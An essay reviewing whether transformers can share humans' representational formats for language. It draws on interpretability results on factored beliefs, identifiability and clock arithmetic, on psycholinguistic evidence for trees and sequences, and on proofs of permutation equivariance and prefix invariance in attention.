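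The table also grows much faster. With five such processes it has 243 entries, which can vary in 242 dimensions (one fewer, because they sum to one). Five separate lists vary in only 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues tested which of the two a transformer learns. They ran five processes at once and replaced each combination of outputs with a single token, so the model saw a stream of 432 different tokens with no sign that five processes had produced it. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the activations, close to the 10 predicted for separate lists. Each process had its own small set of directions, roughly at right angles to those of the others. The result was similar when the activation vectors had 480 entries, enough to hold the whole table.

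The separate lists lose no information here, so a model could learn them simply because they work. To test whether transformers are biased toward them, Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens with random ones. A real token is evidence about all five processes, but a random one is evidence about none, and an observer can't tell which is which. This makes the beliefs about the five processes correlated, and separate lists can't record correlations. At every level of noise, the models' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later expanded and recovered the missing information. Recurrent networks showed the same tendency, though less clearly.

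This preference comes from how these networks learn. It does not follow from any theorem about prediction, since the joint table always predicts at least as well and sometimes better.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended the work to processes that respond to one another's outputs, which they call agents. They proved that an observer who sees all the outputs can still keep a separate belief about each agent, and found that transformers do so. They also replaced the part of the activations that represents one agent with what it would have been after a different sequence. The model's predictions then moved about 98 percent of the way to those of an ideal observer with the changed belief. So the model's output depends on each belief separately, as the operational definition of format requires. This kind of steering was not possible for every process they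 tried.

In another of their experiments, the agents stayed the same but the data left out one agent's outputs. The ideal observer's beliefs no longer separated, and needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The transformers also used more dimensions, 27 on average instead of 16. The same hidden process can therefore lead to different structures, depending on how much of it appears in the data. Ehrlich and colleagues add that one process may divide into parts in several ways, and that nobody yet knows which division a transformer would learn.

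### What identical predictions guarantee

The strongest theorems that link predictions to representations come from the study of identifiability, which asks how much of a model's inner workings one could determine from its output probabilities. They concern the last step of the model. Let *f*(*c*) be the final vector after context *c*, and *g*(*y*) the list of weights that the model uses to compute the score of token *y*. The probability of *y* is then

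P(*y* | *c*) = exp(*f*(*c*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ<sub>y′</sub> exp(*f*(*c*) · *g*(*y*′))

where the dot stands for a weighted sum. In the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, the bottom line cancels:

log [P(are | *c*) / P(is | *c*)] = *f*(*c*) · (*g*(are) − *g*(is))

If a second model makes identical predictions, its own vectors must give the same number on the right. Each pair of tokens provides one such equation. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that with enough independent pairs, the equations determine the second model's vector from the first's:

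*f*′(*c*) = *A* *f*(*c*)

The two models' final vectors are then equal up to an invertible linear map *A*, a matrix that is the same for every context.

"Enough" means as many independent pairs as the vector has entries, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. If the vector has 768 entries, the model needs at least 769 tokens, and their weights must not all lie in a lower-dimensional space. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so it should meet the condition easily.

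Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" the log ratio of "are" to "is" is 3.5 and that of "are" to "were" is 1. One model might store these as (3.5, 1). Another might store their sum and difference, (4.5, 2.5), and recover the first log ratio by averaging the two entries. The second model's entries mix number with tense, but the map between the two representations is linear and reversible.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have vectors of different lengths. Identical predictions then guarantee a linear match only between the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions. The rest can differ in any way. They also study which properties carry over between models with identical predictions. Suppose a weighted sum of the entries in one model's final vector after a text shows how the model would answer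 if someone appended the question "Is the text written in English?". The same is true of every model with the same predictions if the relevant directions lie in the part that affects predictions, but there is no guarantee if they lie outside it.

A linear match of this kind is much weaker than a shared format. Linear maps can stretch and shear, so they don't preserve distances or angles. One model's final vectors may work as locations, where distance matters, even if the other's don't. A more serious limitation is that the match covers only the final vector, which the model uses at the current position only to compute scores for the next token. If the model used anything like a tree, it did so in earlier layers. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes identifiability for those layers as an open problem.

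The proof doesn't depend on how a system computes *f*(*c*). It would hold for a transformer, a recurrent network or a program that parses the sentence into a tree and then converts the tree into a vector. If that program and a system with only a running marker gave identical probabilities, their final vectors would match too. Because the match follows from the predictions, it adds no evidence about format beyond what the predictions already provide. Nayebi's result on equivalent memories has a similar limit, since it determines which distinctions two agents draw but not how they encode them.

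### When predictions are only nearly identical

The theorem requires two models to make exactly the same predictions, which trained models never do. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating their vectors.

The construction uses two models. In the first, each context has one strongly favoured label, and contexts that share a label form a cluster. The second has the same clusters in a different arrangement, so clusters that are neighbours in the first model may be far apart in the second. As the weight vectors *g*(*y*) get longer, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same label in each context. In one numerical example, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the linear match between the models stayed near zero.

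The construction works because the theorem relies on log ratios, and the loss barely depends on the log ratios of improbable tokens. Suppose a word's true probability is one in a million and a model assigns it one in ten million. The error in the logarithm is 2.3, about two thirds of the 3.5 that separates "are" from "is" in the cabinet example. Yet this error adds only about two millionths of a bit to the average loss in that context. In most contexts nearly all of the vocabulary is improbable, so a model can predict extremely well and still violate many of the equations in the proof.

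Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in practice. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, with final vectors of just two numbers so they could plot them. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their vectors scored only 0.55 on a scale where 1 means a perfect linear match. The experiment is weaker than the theorem, because the models' predictions also differed, with a divergence of over 1.1.

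Text may constrain models more than this. For models trained almost to perfection, the result assumes that each input has only one correct label. But most contexts in language allow several continuations, and the loss penalises errors in the probabilities of all the common ones. Nielsen and colleagues point out, however, that often only a few next tokens are plausible.

They also define a stricter distance between models, which gives weight to errors in the log probabilities of improbable labels. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the vectors (on a scale from 0 to 1) is at most 2*M*ε, where *M* is the number of entries. For a vector with 768 entries, this bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.00065. In small experiments, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar vectors, so size may produce some of the agreement that the loss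 alone does not.

### The same behaviour with different insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies image networks that behave identically for practical purposes but have very different internals. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's position as input and outputting that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every possible input. Plotting each internal unit as a picture also shows how the network builds up the result.

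One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing their favorites as parents for the next generation. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same architecture, gave it random weights and trained it by gradient descent until it could copy the skull. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and earlier units show a patchwork of patterns that look little like a skull.

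Changing a single weight shows the difference. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the picture in ways that make no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network computes one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled because things that should vary separately vary together.

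Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network might be just as orderly as the evolved one but use different coordinates, so that the right combination of units would show the symmetry. They plotted combinations of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The evolved network still varied in sensible ways and the trained one still didn't.

The two networks have different formats by the operational definition, because only one supports an operation such as opening the mouth while leaving everything else in place. No data about their outputs could reveal this. It is less clear how far the result applies to language models. The evolved network came from a long line of different pictures, which favoured structure that was easy to vary, while the other was trained on only one picture. A language model's training text is full of variations on the same constructions,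 which puts more pressure on it to reuse a mechanism than a single picture would. Kumar and colleagues do cite some signs of fracture in language models. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. They concede that such errors become harder to find in larger models, but argue that the skull shows how flawless behaviour can hide the problem.

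An older example involves arithmetic on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer does such sums. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a slightly different network also places the numbers around a circle but uses another method. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, like finding the right slice of a pizza.

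For numbers *a* and *b* on a clock with *p* hours, the two methods give a possible answer *c* these scores, where *k* is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle:

clock: cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

pizza: |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

Both are highest for the right answer, but the extra factor in the second is zero when *a* and *b* are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The network has several circles with the numbers in different orders, which compensates for this. When Zhong and colleagues left it only one circle, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4 percent.

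Small changes in the design determined which method a network learned. A standard transformer used the clock method, which requires multiplication that attention can perform. A network with fixed attention weights used the pizza method, which needs only absolute values. Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the two methods as they varied the strength of attention and the width of the network. Probing only for the circle would have detected it in both kinds of network but would not have shown that they use its points differently.

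### How far separately trained models converge

Later work found more agreement than these cases suggest. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for what separately trained models have in common regardless of their coordinates. For a given task, the method finds the model's core, a small set of directions in the activations. Keeping only these directions preserves the behaviour, and removing them destroys it.

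Schiffman trained three small transformers on the same four-state process from different random starting points, and their weights ended up almost unrelated. Each model had a three-dimensional core within its 64 dimensions. The cores were nearly perpendicular to each other, but a linear map related them with a correlation of about 0.99. Schiffman then fitted a linear rule for how each core changes from one token to the next. The rules' eigenvalues, which describe how a linear rule behaves regardless of the coordinates, matched each other and those of the process that generated the data. This is better evidence of a common format than a match between vectors, because it concerns how the cores' contents change.

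Clock arithmetic gave a more mixed result. All three of Schiffman's networks learned to rotate points around circles, but they used different circles and different numbers of them. After the networks had solved the task, further training with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, expanded their cores from about 15 to 50 dimensions as they spread the same computation over more circles. Without the penalty, the cores stayed small. The data were the same throughout, so the number of copies of the mechanism depended on weight decay, a detail of the training procedure.

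Schiffman also studied subject–verb agreement in six language models from four families, the largest with over 200 times as many weights as the smallest. In each, a single direction in the later layers controlled whether singular or plural verbs were more likely. In one model given "The key next to the cabinets", reversing this direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Reversing it while the models generated longer passages produced text such as "all men is created equal", and the errors extended to verbs that had not been used to find the direction. Across families, the models' positions along this direction correlated at between 0.62 and 0.94.

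This is strong evidence that the models share a variable for grammatical number, but it reveals little about how they structure the rest of the sentence. Any model that gets these verbs right must have a direction for number in its final vector, and that direction holds only the result of finding the subject. A model could set it by building a tree or by keeping a running marker.

A second task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". To do this, it has to detect that John's name has come up twice. Schiffman found one core at the second "John" and another at the end of the sentence, and fitted a linear rule that predicts how altering the first changes the second. After a change of coordinates, a rule from one model explained on average 60 percent of the response in another, compared with 77 percent for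 that other model's own rule. The models therefore share part of an operation between positions. But all six are transformers trained by gradient descent, so we can't conclude from their agreement that the text alone is responsible.

Marconato and colleagues offer an explanation based on the statistics of text. In many models, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". They prove that, within the part of the space that affects predictions, the two vectors are parallel exactly when the log ratio of the first pair's probabilities is the same multiple of the second pair's in every context. If English has this regularity, any model that predicts English perfectly will have the parallel vectors. They think regularities in human writing probably explain such patterns, though their proof applies to any strings, not only human writing.

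Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, attribute linear structure to the architecture instead. Attention and the final step both read the vectors through weighted sums, so any information passed through them must lie along the same directions in every context. Stated this way, their theorem comes close to restating its assumption that the information is linearly decodable. Their experiment is more informative. They trained a transformer to divide on a clock with 97 hours, but replaced its final weighted sums with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 percent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20 percent, and the numbers did not form a circle. With some other random initial weights, the numbers did form a circle and the probe succeeded. The data and the task were the same in every run, so whether the numbers formed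 a circle depended on the output step and the initial weights.

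## The format of human linguistic representation

Researchers can inspect a network that does clock arithmetic to see which method it uses, but they mostly have to infer the format of human linguistic representation from behaviour. Klein's claim that transformers lack the human format depends on such an inference, because it assumes that human linguistic performance requires supralinear formats, such as trees and graphs. Klein supports this assumption by citing mental rotation, Chomsky's early work on syntax and the debate over a language of thought, then takes it for granted in the rest of the paper.

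### What response times can reveal

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings each. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object at different angles, and the other half showed an object and its mirror image. The participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", and were right 96.8 percent of the time.

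For the "same" pairs, response times rose in a straight line with the angle between the two objects, by an average of about a second for every 60 degrees. They went from about one second at zero degrees to between four and six seconds, depending on the person, at 180 degrees. All the participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other. Turning an object in depth took no longer than turning it in the plane of the page, although it changes the drawing in a much more complicated way. This suggests that people were mentally turning a representation of a solid object, not of a flat drawing.

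Many psychologists concluded that mental images have a picture-like format. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, objected that an experiment can only test a format together with the processes that operate on it, and that a different format with different processes can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose one theory holds that people turn an inner picture by applying a process *T* to it again and again. Let *f* be a translation that converts every such picture into a set of propositions without losing any distinction, and let *f*<sup>−1</sup> be the translation back. A rival theory can then hold that people apply this process to the propositions:

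*T*\* = *f* · *T* · *f*<sup>−1</sup>

Read from right to left, the operations translate the propositions into a picture, turn it slightly, and translate the result back. If we change the process that produces the response in a similar way, the two theories have matching steps and predict the same answers. If the matching steps also take equally long, the theories predict the same response times.

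In practice, the rival process can be much simpler than this formula. In Anderson's example, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. According to one theory, they store the letter as a grid of ones and zeros and rotate the grid in small steps. According to the other, they store propositions about the letter's line segments and the angles of its main points from an axis, and change those angles in small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer to judge a letter that is tilted further. Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had objected that a description should be especially easy to turn by 180 degrees, because one only has to reverse relations such as left and right. Anderson replied that a computer can also turn a grid by 180 degrees in one step, so both theories need the extra assumption that turning is gradual.

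Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, answered that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusion, because differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. The theorem guarantees that a suitable process exists for the rival theory, but that process may be very complicated and may have to run implausibly fast to match the original theory's timing. If psychologists could use only operations whose speeds they had already established in other tasks, they could rule out many rivals.

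Anderson agreed that simplicity and efficiency could narrow the choice, but expected them to show at most whether people have one format or several. Simplicity favours a single format for everything, while efficiency favours several, because well-designed systems tend to have special formats for the kinds of information they process often. The programming language Lisp, for example, originally had only lists, and a later version added arrays and strings because lists were too inefficient for some work. Anderson found this a compelling reason to expect three formats in people, for spatial, verbal-sequential and abstract information.

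The objection is less damaging if a format is identified by its operations and invariants. A person might represent a letter as a set of propositions and be able to rotate it through any angle while keeping the distances between its points the same. The propositions would then support the same operation as a picture, with the same invariants, and so form a derived format that matches the picture in every respect relevant to rotation. Anderson came close to this view, agreeing that the distinction between two models seems almost meaningless once their operations match. Klein allows human formats to be derived, and both sides of the imagery debate propose supralinear formats, so the premise doesn't depend on which side is right. But an experiment tests only a few operations, and a system with much less structure might pass the same test.

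### Chomsky's argument from nested dependencies

Klein reads a 1956 paper by Chomsky as showing that no merely linear format is enough for syntax. The paper's target was finite-state devices, which produce or check a sentence one word at a time. Such a device is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its current state alone determines which words can come next. Chomsky's examples place pairs such as "if ... then" and "either ... or" inside one another. Subject–verb agreement can nest in the same way:

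The keys that the boy who the dogs chase wants are on the table.

The verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects: "chase" goes with "dogs", "wants" with "boy", and "are" with "keys". Each noun can be singular or plural, so three nouns have eight possible patterns, each requiring a different series of verbs. If the device were in the same state after two of these patterns, it would accept the same verbs after both and be wrong about one of them. It therefore needs at least 8 states after three nouns, 1,024 after ten, and 2<sup>*n*</sup> after *n*. If grammar sets no limit on the nesting, no device with a fixed number of states can accept all the grammatical sentences of this kind and reject the ungrammatical ones.

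The conclusion depends on nesting having no depth limit. If English stopped at three levels, a few dozen states could track the agreement. Chomsky acknowledged this and replied that linguists treat languages as infinite because doing so makes them simpler to describe. A finite-state device needs new states for every level, whereas a grammar needs only one agreement rule.

The proof also doesn't rule out linear formats. A device can check nested agreement to any depth with a stack, a list that can grow as needed and changes only at its end. The device adds "singular" or "plural" to the list for each noun. At each verb, it compares the verb with the last item and then removes that item. So finite-state devices fail because their memory is limited, not because language requires a memory shaped like a tree. Klein could reply that the stack only checks the verbs, and that understanding the sentence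 also requires a record of which words belong together. That is plausible, but supporting it requires evidence about how people interpret sentences, which Chomsky's proof does not provide.

### Evidence that people group words

Some of this evidence comes from children. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had 30 children between the ages of three and five ask a toy figure questions, using prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The children made many mistakes, including "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" But none of them moved the first "is" to the front and asked "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", as the linear rule for questions would require.

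Adults also group words when they interpret a phrase. In a row with one red ball followed by two blue ones, the second ball is blue, so someone who took "second" and "blue" as separate descriptions would choose it for "second blue ball". Someone who first groups "blue" with "ball" would choose the third ball, which is the second of the blue ones. *Hierarchy in language interpretation* (Coopmans, De Hoop and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with phrases like this, in which people used the grouped interpretation.

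Wei Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how people group words without asking them about meaning. According to the abstract in Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring*, they asked 372 speakers of Chinese, English or both to infer which words to delete from a sentence. People tended to delete constituents, the groups of words that form a branch of the sentence's syntax tree.

Brain imaging provides further evidence. Uddén and colleagues (2019) conclude from a review that a network in the frontal and temporal lobes helps to build hierarchies, and that music and language activate it in similar ways. Such evidence can show that certain regions work harder when a task involves hierarchy, but not what structure their representations have. Anderson similarly argued that even if one half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the other at verbal ones, both could be using propositions. *Confirmation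 and the Computational Paradigm* goes further and argues that no evidence can decide between computational models unless the states they postulate correspond to types of brain state.

### The language of thought

Klein's remaining support comes from theories of thought. The language of thought hypothesis, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived in 1975, proposes that people think in a mental language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, its supporters hold that complex thoughts consist of simpler parts, and that the meaning of the whole depends on the parts and their arrangement. Most also hold that some thoughts have logical structure, with counterparts of words like "and", "not" and "if". A part in this sense must have a meaning of its own. In the sentence "Anna sang and Ben danced", "Anna sang" is such a part, but "sang and Ben"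 is not.

Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum collected newer evidence for the hypothesis in 2023. They look for a cluster of six properties, including separate parts, predicates that apply to arguments, and logical operators. In tests of visual memory, for example, people may forget an object's colour and still remember its orientation, which suggests they store the two as separate parts. Infants who can barely talk also seem to reason by elimination, expecting an object to be in one of two places once they learn it isn't in the other.

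Quilty-Dunn and colleagues don't think all mental representations have this format. Fodor also allowed for images alongside mental sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such pluralism as widespread in cognitive science. One reason is that each format represents some things poorly. A map shows many spatial relations at once, but no map is the negation of another, so someone who thought only in maps would have trouble thinking that a concert will not take place.

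This work supports Klein's premise only indirectly, because the hypothesis is primarily about beliefs, reasoning and planning, not linguistic processing. A listener might use linear patterns to process a sentence and still end up with a structured thought. The listener would then represent the sentence's meaning in a supralinear format, but perhaps not its syntax.

### Evidence for less structure

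Most people have trouble with the sentence about the keys, the boy and the dogs, and one more level of nesting would make it nearly impossible to follow. In 1999 Edward Gibson and James Thomas reported that readers found sentences with this structure no less acceptable when the middle verb was missing, as in "The keys that the boy who the dogs chase are on the table." A reader who had built the whole tree should notice that "the boy" has no verb.

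The usual explanation for why people struggle with deeply nested sentences is that they know the rule but run out of memory, just as someone who knows how to multiply can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their head. With pencil and paper, people can work out both. But memory for trees doesn't explain every difficulty. In Dutch, some constructions put the verbs in the same order as their nouns, so the dependencies cross instead of nesting. Crossing dependencies are harder to describe with grammars that build only simple trees, yet Emmon Bach and colleagues found in 1986 that Dutch speakers coped better with them than German speakers did with nested ones. Poletiek, Hagoort and Bocanegra (2025), in *Recalling sequences from memory can explain the distribution of recursive structures*, base their account of nested structures on how people remember sequences.

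Stefan Frank, Rens Bod and Morten Christiansen argued in 2012 that everyday language use is largely sequential. Part of their evidence came from reading times, because people read less predictable words more slowly. Frank and Bod had found that models of word-class sequences predicted reading times better than grammars that build trees. Victoria Fossum and Roger Levy reanalysed the comparison the same year, and the difference disappeared once they took better account of how often particular words follow one another. They also found that tree-building grammars predicted reading times better when they included information about individual words. The reading times therefore don't clearly favour either sequences or trees.

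Newer work uses structural priming. Just after encountering a sentence, people process others with the same structure more easily and are more likely to produce them. Someone who has just read aloud "the boy gave the girl the book" is more likely to describe a picture with the same construction than with the one in "gave the book to the girl". Psychologists have often taken this as evidence that people represent constituents.

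Nielsen and Christiansen (2023), in *Does he hears a prime I prefer the?*, tested whether fragments that are not constituents also prime each other. Participants saw three words at a time and decided whether they could occur together in an English sentence. Some consecutive fragments had no words in common but had the same sequence of word classes, such as "in a short" and "of the best" (preposition, determiner, adjective). Participants responded to the second fragment faster than after a fragment with a different sequence, by an average of 32 milliseconds in an experiment with 40 participants and 31 milliseconds in a second experiment with 57. When the first fragment had the same word classes in reverse order, responses were 58 milliseconds slower than when the order matched, so the effect depends on the order of the word classes and not just on which ones appear.

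The evidence for the 31-millisecond difference was weaker than for the other two, because its 95 percent interval just included zero. Nielsen and Christiansen also looked at transcripts of telephone conversations. They left out verbatim repetitions and any repetition that constituents could explain. Speakers still reused word-class sequences from the other person's last turn slightly more often than in comparison transcripts, which the researchers made by mixing in turns from unrelated conversations.

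One weakness of the early work is that "of the best" can be a constituent, as in "He is one of the best." Nielsen said in *Are Trees Real?*, an episode of the podcast Because Language, that their first experiment had accidentally included such cases, and that they later searched a large corpus for sequences that almost never form constituents. The interview was about a 2026 paper with four experiments, two with 40 participants each and two with 200. Constituents and non-constituents produced similar priming. Another experiment tested whether people mentally complete each fragment into a phrase. If they did, a whole phrase such as "live in a car" should prime better than the fragment "live in a", but it did not.

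These results are good evidence that people represent some sequences of word classes as sequences, but weaker evidence against trees. A reader who builds a tree word by word will have an unfinished tree after "live in a", with a gap where the noun should go, and two unfinished trees of the same shape might prime each other. Some theories, such as Mark Steedman's combinatory categorial grammar, count many such fragments as constituents. Nielsen and Christiansen object that a fragment fits into so many possible structures that it would partly activate too many at once, and priming would no longer be specific to a construction. But they also cite a 2003 experiment by Christoph Scheepers that counts against a purely sequential account. In that experiment, sentences with the same surface order had different priming effects depending on which noun a relative clause attached to.

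Nielsen says that he and Christiansen can't claim to show that there are no trees, only that there is more than trees. Christiansen goes further, though he calls his view a hypothesis. He thinks trees play little part in ordinary conversation, where people have to reply within a few hundred milliseconds and can often get by with shallow processing.

### How much of Klein's premise survives

If "requires" means that nothing else could do the job, the premise is false. Each person uses only a finite number of sentences, and for any finite set of sentences one can build a finite-state device that accepts exactly those. This doesn't mean that people work like that device. A pocket calculator that handles only eight digits could be a huge table of sums, but if it adds column by column and carries, its format is still place-value notation. Similarly, a person whose memory gives out after two levels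 of nesting could still be building trees. The children's questions, the interpretation of "second blue ball" and the deletion of whole constituents are good evidence for the weaker claim that people use a supralinear format for some linguistic tasks.

If people also rely on sequences of word classes for some tasks, as the priming experiments suggest, a system restricted to linear formats could share one of the formats people use. Klein's conclusion that transformers do not process language as we do would then hold for interpreting a phrase like "second blue ball", but perhaps not for replying quickly in conversation.

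The premise is also more plausible for derived formats than for basic ones. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026) suggests that the human language system may encode linguistic structure in patterns of activity across many units, as large language models do. On that view, people and transformers could have similar basic formats, and any trees in people would be derived from them. This would not refute the premise, because Klein already expects the brain's maps to be derived from simpler operations. But a transformer's use of vectors would no longer be a reason to think it differs from us.

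The behavioural evidence poses a more direct problem for Klein. In Liu's experiment, ChatGPT also tended to delete whole constituents. The neural network that Coopmans and colleagues tested could reproduce people's choices for "second blue ball", but when the researchers made its training examples ambiguous, it no longer generalised the way people do. If deleting constituents is evidence that people use trees, it is also some evidence that ChatGPT does. To accept the inference for people and reject it for transformers, Klein needs an independent reason to think that a transformer can't support trees. Klein looks for one in the architecture.

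## The argument that transformers support only list-like formats

Klein's argument rests on two theorems about word order. In a transformer without a mask, such as BERT, shuffling the input vectors only shuffles the output vectors. In a left-to-right model, later words never change what the model computed at earlier positions, a property called prefix invariance. Klein infers that a transformer's residual stream is at best a list. Each theorem holds for every transformer of its kind, whatever text it was trained on, so the argument depends on the inference from the theorems to a claim about format.

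### Shuffling the input of an unmasked transformer

Let *X* be the table of vectors that enters a layer, with one row per position. A permutation matrix *P* is a grid of zeros and ones that puts the rows of *X* in a different order when the two are multiplied. For a transformer *T* without a mask,

*T*(*PX*) = *P* *T*(*X*)

Klein calls this permutation invariance, but the usual term is equivariance, as in the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024). When the items on a shopping bill are reordered, the total is invariant because it stays the same, while a column showing the tax on each item is equivariant because its entries move with the items.

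The proof for attention takes a few lines. Let *W*<sub>q</sub>, *W*<sub>k</sub> and *W*<sub>v</sub> be the weights that produce the queries, keys and values. The table of scores, which compares every query with every key, is

*A*(*X*) = *XW*<sub>q</sub>(*XW*<sub>k</sub>)<sup>T</sup>

where the raised T means that rows and columns trade places. Putting *PX* in place of *X* gives

*A*(*PX*) = *PXW*<sub>q</sub>*W*<sub>k</sub><sup>T</sup>*X*<sup>T</sup>*P*<sup>T</sup> = *P* *A*(*X*) *P*<sup>T</sup>

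These are the same scores with their rows and columns shuffled. The softmax function turns each row of scores into weights that sum to one. It treats all the entries in a row alike, so it produces the same weights as before, in shuffled places. The layer then multiplies the weights by the values:

*P* softmax(*A*) *P*<sup>T</sup> *PXW*<sub>v</sub> = *P* softmax(*A*) *XW*<sub>v</sub>

The middle terms cancel because *P*<sup>T</sup> undoes *P*. The rest of the layer processes each row separately, so the order of the rows does not affect the result. Each layer therefore passes the same table to the next in shuffled order, and *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) extends this result to the whole network by induction.

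Suppose an unmasked model with no positional encodings continues "cats eat fish and" with "rats". The prediction comes from the row for "and". If "cats" and "fish" trade places, that row is still last, so the model also continues "fish eat cats and" with "rats". Klein adds that "and fish cats eat" would also give "rats", but this doesn't follow. The row for "and" would still predict "rats", but a program that generates text reads the last row, which now belongs to "eat". The example would work only if transformers were invariant in the strict sense.

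Real models can tell these sentences apart because they add a positional encoding to each word's vector. The theorem still holds, because shuffling the rows after this step moves each word's positional encoding along with the word. *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (2023) extends the point to training. It proves that the weights that produce the starting vectors come out the same whether or not one shuffles the rows before they enter the layers.

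Klein concludes that the basic format of the unmasked residual stream is a multiset, an unordered collection that can contain duplicates. He compares it to a bag of Scrabble tiles, each a vector of 768 numbers. The layers can rescale or reweight each tile on its own, compare every tile with every other, and form weighted sums of the whole bag. No operation gives a particular pair of tiles a special relationship. This conclusion follows almost deductively from his definition of format in terms of operations and guarantees.

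The layers might still use the positional encodings to build a richer derived format on top of the multiset. Klein accepts this and calls the question open, but he found a sign that the original position information doesn't last. Using one sentence and the first GPT, he checked which positional encoding each of nine vectors most resembled. Every vector matched its own position at the start, but only three still did after one layer. (GPT has a mask, so this is indirect evidence about models without one.) The check only detects position information in its original form. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different texts almost surely give different last vectors, even if the texts are two orderings of the same words. The information is therefore still present, and the layers may have moved it to other directions in the vectors.

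Equivariance also can't exclude graphs, because ordinary operations on graphs are equivariant too. Take the graph of A, B and C stored as a grid *N*, with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes, and let *X* hold one value per node. Then *NX* gives each node the sum of its neighbours' values. Renumbering the nodes changes *N* to *PNP*<sup>T</sup> and *X* to *PX*, and the result is

*PNP*<sup>T</sup>*PX* = *P*(*NX*)

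This matches the last line of the proof for attention, except that the grid of edges replaces the attention weights. A transformer computes those weights from the contents of the vectors. If the query at "cabinet" matches only the key at "keys", the weight from "cabinet" to "keys" is near one and the other weights from "cabinet" are near zero. The table rows for the two words then have a special relationship, which they keep when the table is shuffled.

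### What the mask guarantees

In a left-to-right model, the weighted sum at position *i* includes only positions up to *i*. If *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the score between the query at *i* and the key at *j*, attention produces

*y*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j≤i</sub> exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>) *v*<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j≤i</sub> exp(*s*<sub>ij</sub>)

*Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie 2025) defines the operation this way, with each new position adding its key and value to those already there. Prefix invariance follows by induction. When a longer text begins with a shorter one, the starting vectors at the shared positions are identical, because each depends only on its token and position. If the vectors at those positions are identical when they enter a layer, the formula gives identical results there, since neither sum goes past *i*. The rest of the layer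 works on each position separately, so the vectors are still identical when they enter the next layer.

Klein thinks the property is only approximate in most real models, which apply the mask before the softmax. He assumes the mask sets hidden scores to zero, in which case each hidden position would add exp(0) = 1 to the denominator. But the standard mask sets hidden scores to minus infinity, or to a negative number so large that its exponential rounds to zero, so hidden positions add nothing.

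For example, suppose the two visible positions have scores of 2 and 1. With the standard mask, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the hidden position had a score of zero, their weights would be 0.67 and 0.24, and the hidden position would get the remaining 0.09. The model would then add 9 percent of the hidden position's value to the sum, which could give it part of the answer during training. The tiny differences that Klein detected are more likely to be rounding errors. This correction helps his case, because the invariant he relies on is exact.

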